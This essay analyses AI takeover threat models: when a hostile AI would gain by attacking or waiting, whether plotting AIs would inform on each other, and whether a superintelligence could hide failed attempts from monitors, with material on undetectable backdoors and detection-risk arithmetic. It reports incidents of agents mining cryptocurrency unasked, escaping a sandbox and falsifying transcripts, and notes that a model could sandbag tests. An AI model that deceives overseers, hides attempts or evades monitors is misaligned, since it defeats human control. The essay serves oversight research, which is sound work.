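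Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that receives a reward r at every step while it is running. At each step there is a probability p that people shut it down for good. It values a reward one step later at γ times as much as the same reward now, where γ is slightly less than 1. If it always cooperates, its expected total is

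r / [1 − γ(1 − p)].

If it seizes control immediately, at a one-off cost C, its total is

γr / (1 − γ) − C.

With γ at 0.99 and p at 1%, cooperation is worth about 50r and seizing control is worth 99r − C. The AI should therefore attack if C, its loss from attacking, is less than about 49 steps' worth of reward. If it should attack, it should do so immediately, because waiting only increases its risk of shutdown.

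This result depends on Saklakov's assumption that an attack always succeeds, which leaves the AI with nothing to prepare. An AI that was still getting stronger would have a reason to wait. Suppose that its chance of success is 10% today, and that its chance of failure halves every year as it gains ability and access. Suppose also that there is a fixed chance each year that it loses its opportunity for good, and that it cares only about whether it eventually takes over. If it can act once a year, its best plan is as follows:

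| Chance of losing its opportunity each year | Best time to act | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | After 1 year | 28% |
| 20% | After 2 years | 50% |
| 5% | After 4 years | 77% |
| 1% | After 6 years | 93% |
| 0.1% | After 9 years | 99% |

Even an AI in a very safe position would act within ten years, because by then it would have almost nothing left to gain from waiting. For it to make sense to wait decades, as Yampolskiy suggests, the AI's prospects would have to improve slowly and its position stay safe. If its chance of failure took ten years to halve and it ran a risk of 0.5% a year, it would do best to wait almost 40 years. An AI that had much more to lose from a failed attack than from a missed opportunity would also wait longer, or never attack.

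Several separate dangers contribute to the yearly risk. If an AI has a 10% chance of being replaced in a given year, a 5% chance of a rival taking over first and a 5% chance of being exposed, its chance of losing its opportunity that year is about 19%. Human defences may also improve, which might lower its chance of success while it waits.

An AI could accept replacement if its successor wanted the same things. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* argues that AIs with less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future should not count on their successors sharing their aims. Two hostile AIs may have different aims, and an AI that cares about its own survival gains nothing from a successor's victory. An AI could try to train its successor to share its aims, but it would have to work in secret, and its own developers had already failed to give it the aims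 they wanted. Redwood Research suggests that developers could make shared aims less likely by changing major parts of the training between models.

Such an AI might do better to make a deal with people. Redwood Research proposes that developers offer to compensate it, through a foundation that represents its interests, for revealing its aims and helping to make later AIs safe. Developers can make this offer now, whereas the AI can't negotiate with a successor that doesn't exist yet. It is difficult, though, to convince the AI that developers will keep their promise.

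Other AIs could also reveal a plot. *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives the example of a takeover that can't happen for at least six months. An AI that cares only about its reward for a shorter task has no reason to join in, and would report the plot if that earned it more. If a plot depended on the silence of 20 independent AIs, each with a 5% chance of informing, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. Twenty copies of the same model would be much less likely to split between informing and staying silent.

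Davidson relied on a similar point when he argued that a single hostile group of AIs could side with people and expose all the others. People could give the informer a contract enforceable in court, whereas AIs plotting to break the law would have little reason to trust each other's promises. Finnveden doubted that people would offer enough to win over AIs with very large ambitions, and he thought that sufficiently capable AIs could confuse people about which group to believe. Davidson answered that some evidence, such as an AI's attempt to copy itself out of the company, would be easy to understand. The plotters might therefore be limited to plans too complicated for an informer to explain.

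The records of an AI's work also become more likely to expose it as tools for reading them improve. Redwood Research expects that people will eventually have trustworthy AIs far more powerful than today's, and ways to directly understand what motivated an earlier model. An odd omission that nobody can interpret in 2026 might be clear evidence in 2030. Developers who want to re-examine this evidence later have to keep the transcripts and the old models where no AI can alter them.

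## Could a careful superintelligence hide its failed attempts?

Old transcripts would matter most if the AI had already tried something and failed. A successful attack may leave nobody able to respond, so people who hope delay will help are mostly hoping to learn from failed attempts. But a failed attempt warns people only if they recognise it as an attempt, and one that nobody recognises is a *silent failure*.

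### Four kinds of failed attempt

An attempt that fails can be:

- *traceless*, if it leaves nothing that the defender could see;
- *unread*, if it leaves a trace that nobody looks at;
- *misread*, if somebody looks at the trace and takes it for an accident or the work of an ordinary criminal;
- *recognised*, if somebody understands what it was.

A failed attempt counts as detected only if a defender recognises it. Nobody can give a real example of a failed attempt that left no trace, because there would be no evidence of it. The 80,000 password guesses that an AI defender missed on a practice network did leave records, but the defender didn't read them.

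A failure can be very noisy and still be misread. In the summer of 1993, the religious group Aum Shinrikyo tried to start an anthrax epidemic from the roof of its building in Tokyo. The neighbours immediately noticed the smell, according to *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004). Five people complained on the first day, and on the third day the local health office received 118 complaints. The group refused to let officials inspect the building. Officials collected fluid from its outside wall but refrigerated the sample without testing it for bacteria, because they didn't suspect the group of making biological weapons. Nobody is known to have caught anthrax, and people largely forgot the incident. Police discovered the group's biological weapons only when they investigated its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995,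 and the public didn't learn until May 1996 what had happened on the roof.

Researchers training an AI agent called ROME also misread a trace at first. According to their paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), a firewall at Alibaba Cloud raised alerts early one morning about their training servers, which seemed to be probing internal systems and mining cryptocurrency. The team assumed that the network was misconfigured or that a hacker had got in. But the alerts kept returning at irregular times, which the team matched to episodes in its training records when the agent was running code. The agent had been mining cryptocurrency on the team's computers without being asked to.

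The ROME team had an advantage over the officials in Tokyo because the problem happened repeatedly and the team could compare the alerts with a second set of records. A single alert might well have remained an unexplained fault.

A failed attempt can set the attacker back even if defenders misread it. Aum Shinrikyo had to leave its building because of the complaints. OpenAI's staff misread the server failure of July 2026, but they still blocked the flaw the agents had used.

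### The case that failures would stay hidden

The pessimistic argument assumes that the AI can predict what defenders will see, makes only attempts it can safely abandon or explain away, and needs few of them.

The AI needs good predictions only for the attempts it makes. It can consider thousands of possible attempts and make only those whose consequences it understands best. It may also know some of the defences well from building or maintaining them.

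The second premise is plausible because an AI at work has an innocent reason for most of what it does, and AIs also make honest mistakes. The SolarWinds hackers' 2019 dry run was an attempt of this kind, since they would have lost very little if it had failed.

People may also get used to misbehaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI models have already cheated on tasks, lied and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the public's reaction as "a collective shrug". They expect people to treat slightly more determined or competent escape attempts as old news.

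But an AI that keeps explaining away its failures may eventually arouse suspicion. Suppose a company's agents accidentally knock out a server about once a year. If a hostile AI causes four more failures and passes them off as accidents, the company will see about five that year. Chance alone would produce that many in only about 0.4% of years. If the company normally has 1,000 such accidents a year, four more won't stand out. A company that tolerates a lot of minor misbehaviour therefore makes a serious attempt easier to hide.

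Yudkowsky and Soares go further on the third premise and doubt that there would be any failures to hide. They write that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots," because an AI capable of killing everyone wouldn't make a clumsy mistake that lets people shut it down at the last second. It might learn all it needed while preparing in secret and then attack once.

They think that any disaster that served as a warning would come from a much less capable AI, and that people might draw the wrong lesson from it. Suppose a terrorist tricked an AI into helping with an attack. The company that made the AI might say that the trick worked only because the AI was too stupid to see through it, and that the solution was to make AI smarter.

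They also doubt that developers could learn much even from a failure they recognised. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to work out the probable cause. AI developers tend instead to retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could often establish why an agent had acted as it did, but only because the agents had written down their reasons.

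### Backdoors that nobody can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves mathematically that a defender can't find one kind of hidden mechanism. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a *backdoor*, here a mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's decision by altering an application very slightly. The model works well when the bank tests it on ordinary applications.

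If the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, the company can plant this kind of backdoor in any model. The backdoor responds only to something like a digital signature, which nobody can produce without the key. The bank has no feasible way to find even one application for which the altered model's decision differs from the original's.

For certain simple models, the backdoor stays hidden even if the bank can examine the training data and every number inside the model. The company follows the agreed training method and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses.

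The standard of hiding is nearly the same as in the square-root law for radio signals, because no test that a computer can run in a reasonable time does noticeably better than guessing. But the reason is different. A patient listener can collect more readings of a faint radio signal, whereas the bank already has all the evidence. To make sense of it, the bank would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer. (They haven't proved that it is.)

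These results apply under narrow conditions. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) notes that the 2022 proofs for fully visible models cover only networks with one hidden layer. In one of the two constructions, people without the key can produce stronger manipulated inputs than the key allows.

Bogdanov and colleagues extend the idea to deeper networks, where the key holder can change an input greatly while hardly changing the output. Even someone with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish these backdoored networks from honest ones. However, the method requires that the network start with a fixed random layer that compresses its input, that later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences very much, and that inputs be whole numbers within a limited range. Today's large language models aren't built like this. Other researchers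 have designed hidden backdoors for language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider those designs far from practical.

The attacker also needs a lot of control over the training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that someone who only slips mislabelled examples into another company's training data can't get this protection. If training can teach a model the secret rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. In Kaneko's tests on four language models, both the model and the defender could learn a simple secret rule, and neither could learn one based on a hard cryptographic problem. However, the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which may be difficult to get.

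For failed attempts, the most important limit is that the proofs show a backdoor can be hidden, but not that the results of using it can be. A borrower who got a loan through the backdoor may still fail to repay it, and the bank may wonder why the model approved the loan. The proofs don't cover password guesses or deliveries of chemicals. They matter most if a hostile AI trains other AIs, such as the one that reads a company's security logs, because people might then never find the backdoor by inspecting the model.

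Defenders would still have some options. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the company trained the model correctly. This could work if the company provides only computing power, but would be much harder if the bank also depends on the company's expertise, as people might depend on the expertise of a superintelligence.

Defenders can also sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. Suppose a program for adding and subtracting gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To add 47 and 35, you could pick a random number, such as 12, ask the program for 47 + 12 and 35 − 12, and then ask it to add the two results, 59 and 23, to get 82. All three answers will be right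 about 61% of the time. If you repeat this 101 times with different random numbers and take the most common result, it will be right at least 99% of the time, even if 47 + 35 is one of the questions the program gets wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods work for some kinds of machine learning, but only where the true answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern. Nobody knows of such a pattern for most of what a language model does.

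### What the AI can't know

The main argument that a superintelligence couldn't hide its failed attempts is that it can't plan for a means of detection it doesn't know about. Andres Freund, for example, found the XZ Utils backdoor by chance, and no description of Linux security would have mentioned him.

The AI may have to risk a probe to find out where the sensors are, and it can't easily check by trial and error how likely an action is to be noticed. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the risk is below 1 in 100,000, it would have to perform the action about 300,000 times without being noticed. So it has to estimate such small risks from what it knows about the defences, and that knowledge may be incomplete.

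Even those 300,000 quiet attempts would reassure the AI only if it could tell when somebody had noticed. If defenders sometimes watch a suspicious agent for weeks before acting, the agent can't conclude from a lack of reaction that it has found a blind spot.

An AI that chooses the attempts that look safest will also tend to underestimate their risk of detection. Suppose 1,000 possible attempts each carry a risk of 1 in 1,000, but the AI's estimates are often wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The attempt that looks safest will seem to have a risk of 1 in 10,000 or less. A careful AI would correct for this bias, but it would need to know how wrong its estimates tend to be.

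Physical actions have especially unpredictable side effects because they affect everything nearby. Machines use power and make noise, and deliveries need drivers. Aum Shinrikyo presumably did not expect 118 complaints in a day. A superintelligence would foresee far more of these side effects than the group did, but seizing control of a country would take many more physical actions than spraying something from a roof.

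Great skill can also attract attention. In July 2026, before anyone had identified the agents that broke into Hugging Face, the company suspected that they came from a leading AI laboratory because they were so sophisticated. Its co-founder Clement Delangue explained this afterwards, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Admits Its AI Model Hacked Hugging Face During a Security Test*. A superintelligence could use less skill than it had, but it would then give up some of its advantage.

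A superintelligence might also have to hide its failed attempts from other AIs. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*, Georgetown University researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer suggests that a group of language models could continuously read a company's logs, which no human could keep up with, and try to piece together signs of an attack. Such a system would read many traces that would otherwise go unread, though it might still misread them.

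It's less clear whether the watching AIs would be independent of the one they watched. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, Abram Demski argued that even if there were hundreds of leading AI companies, they would all use similar methods and data, so their AIs might behave alike. Thane Ruthenis thought that people couldn't make a real deal with a superintelligence, because they couldn't check whether it was keeping its promises, and any tools it gave them for checking would contain flaws they would miss. People who relied on one superintelligence to watch another would have the same problem. They would be safer if the watching AI only had to point to evidence they could understand for themselves.

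Weaker AIs will probably also fail visibly before any AI can hide this well, especially if they expect their developers to replace them soon, which would give them a reason to take risks. OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack by having other AIs read its agents' reasoning and actions, although Yudkowsky and Soares may be right that people will draw the wrong lessons. A later, more careful AI will have to deal with the sensors that people built in response to earlier failures.

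### How much risk could it afford?

Suppose a hostile AI wants to keep its total risk of exposure below 1%. If its attempts are independent, then by the repeated-attempts formula, the risk of each one must stay below about 1% divided by the number of attempts. That is about 1 in 1,000 for ten attempts and 1 in 100,000 for 1,000 attempts. An AI in a desperate position could accept much more risk. If it accepted a 50% chance of exposure, it could make 1,000 attempts at a risk of about 1 in 1,400 each.

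The answer changes if the AI can use the same gap in the defences for all 1,000 attempts. If the gap is real, none of the attempts carries any risk, and if it isn't, the AI will almost certainly be caught. The AI therefore only needs to be 99% sure that the gap is real, and making 5,000 attempts instead of 50 hardly changes its risk.

The gap also has to stay open. Suppose that before each attempt, a routine change of sensors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of closing the gap, and the AI can't tell if it has closed. The gap then has only about a 37% chance of still being open after 1,000 attempts.

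An AI that is unsure how likely it is to be noticed has to be more careful. In the next table, the AI estimates that each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being noticed. The last two columns show its total risk if there is a 5% chance that the real figure is much higher.

| Attempts | Estimate certainly right | 5% chance that the real risk is 1 in 1,000 | 5% chance that the real risk is 1 in 10 |
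|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.06% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 5.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 4.1% | 5.9% |

In the last column, even ten attempts are too risky. Most of the danger comes from the possibility that the AI has misunderstood the defences, for example because there is a sensor it doesn't know about. Making each attempt a little quieter wouldn't help much. The AI would have to become more certain about the defences, and it might need to probe them to do that.

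A superintelligence could probably hide a handful of failed attempts in systems it knew well, but it seems much less likely that it could hide thousands across unfamiliar networks, factories and countries, unless they all relied on the same blind spot.

### Reading old records again

People can recognise a failed attack years later, even if they overlooked or misread the evidence at the time. The sample from the 1993 attack stayed in storage until November 1999, when the local authorities agreed, after long negotiation, to let scientists test it. The tests continued until 2001 and found anthrax bacteria of a strain consistent with what members of the group had said in court.

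Investigators can also discover an attack that nobody has confessed to. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes a sabotage program from 2005 that secretly altered the results of precise engineering and physics calculations. Somebody uploaded part of it to VirusTotal, a public malware-checking service, nearly ten years before the researchers understood what it was, and almost none of the service's detection tools flagged it. The name "fast16" appeared in a list leaked from an American intelligence agency in 2017, beside the comment "Nothing to see here". The researchers connected the two while searching old files for an unusual design that several advanced hacking tools share. The sabotage may well have succeeded, so this isn't an example of a failed attempt, but it shows that investigators can expose an attack by connecting two records that mean little separately.

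AI may make this kind of work much cheaper. SentinelOne, the security company behind that research, turned the investigation into an eight-stage test for AI models. According to its *AI vs AI* (2026), two of the six model families tested completed the investigation, though both made real errors. The models had an easier task than the original researchers in one respect, because whoever set the test knew there was something to find.

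Better records can also correct a roughly right description. Early news reports described the Hugging Face attacker as an autonomous agent. Outside investigators then spent six days reconstructing how a group of agents had formed and worked together, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

An AI is more likely to be caught if defenders can reread old records. Suppose that each of its 1,000 attempts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being noticed at the time, and a further 1 in 10,000 chance of being recognised from the records before the AI is ready to attack. Its total risk rises from 1% to about 10%. The AI can't undo an old failure by being more careful now. Later reading therefore makes waiting more dangerous for an AI that has already failed a few times, but hardly affects one that plans to attack next week.

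To recognize a failed attempt later, defenders need records that survive and are accurate. Only one sample remained from the 1993 attack, and many companies delete their logs after a few months. The falsified transcripts that METR found at OpenAI would mislead anyone who relied on them later. A second record that the AI can't change, such as a firewall's log, makes falsification much easier to discover. Defenders may also recognize an attempt too late for it to help. The police learned about the 1993 attack only because the same group had attacked again.

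### What the two sides disagree about

Both sides can accept the formula for total risk, but they disagree about how many attempts a superintelligence would need and how accurately it could judge the risk of each one. Both questions depend on how much it can learn about the world by thinking and doing its ordinary work. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to need no visible failures. People who expect visible failures think that too many of the facts that matter, such as who happens to be measuring the speed of a login, aren't written down anywhere.

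They also disagree about whether anyone as capable as the attacker would be trying to detect it. Buterin complains that *AI 2027* gives enormous new powers to one side while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He argues, for example, that if 100 million copies of a superintelligence couldn't write software without serious security flaws, superintelligence would be much weaker than the scenario assumes. Similar reasoning could apply to hiding. If one AI can predict every sensor, another AI of similar ability should be good at placing sensors where the first wouldn't expect them. Kokotajlo and Demski could accept this and still be pessimistic, because they don't expect people to have such an AI on their side.

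Researchers could test part of this dispute by giving an AI a description of a network it had never seen, asking it to estimate the chance that each of a long list of harmless actions would raise an alert, and then carrying out the actions. If actions that it gave a 1 in 1,000 chance raised an alert one time in 50, its estimates would be far less accurate than hiding 1,000 attempts requires. A good score would be worrying, but a bad score would be less informative, because an AI could give wrong answers on purpose to seem harmless.
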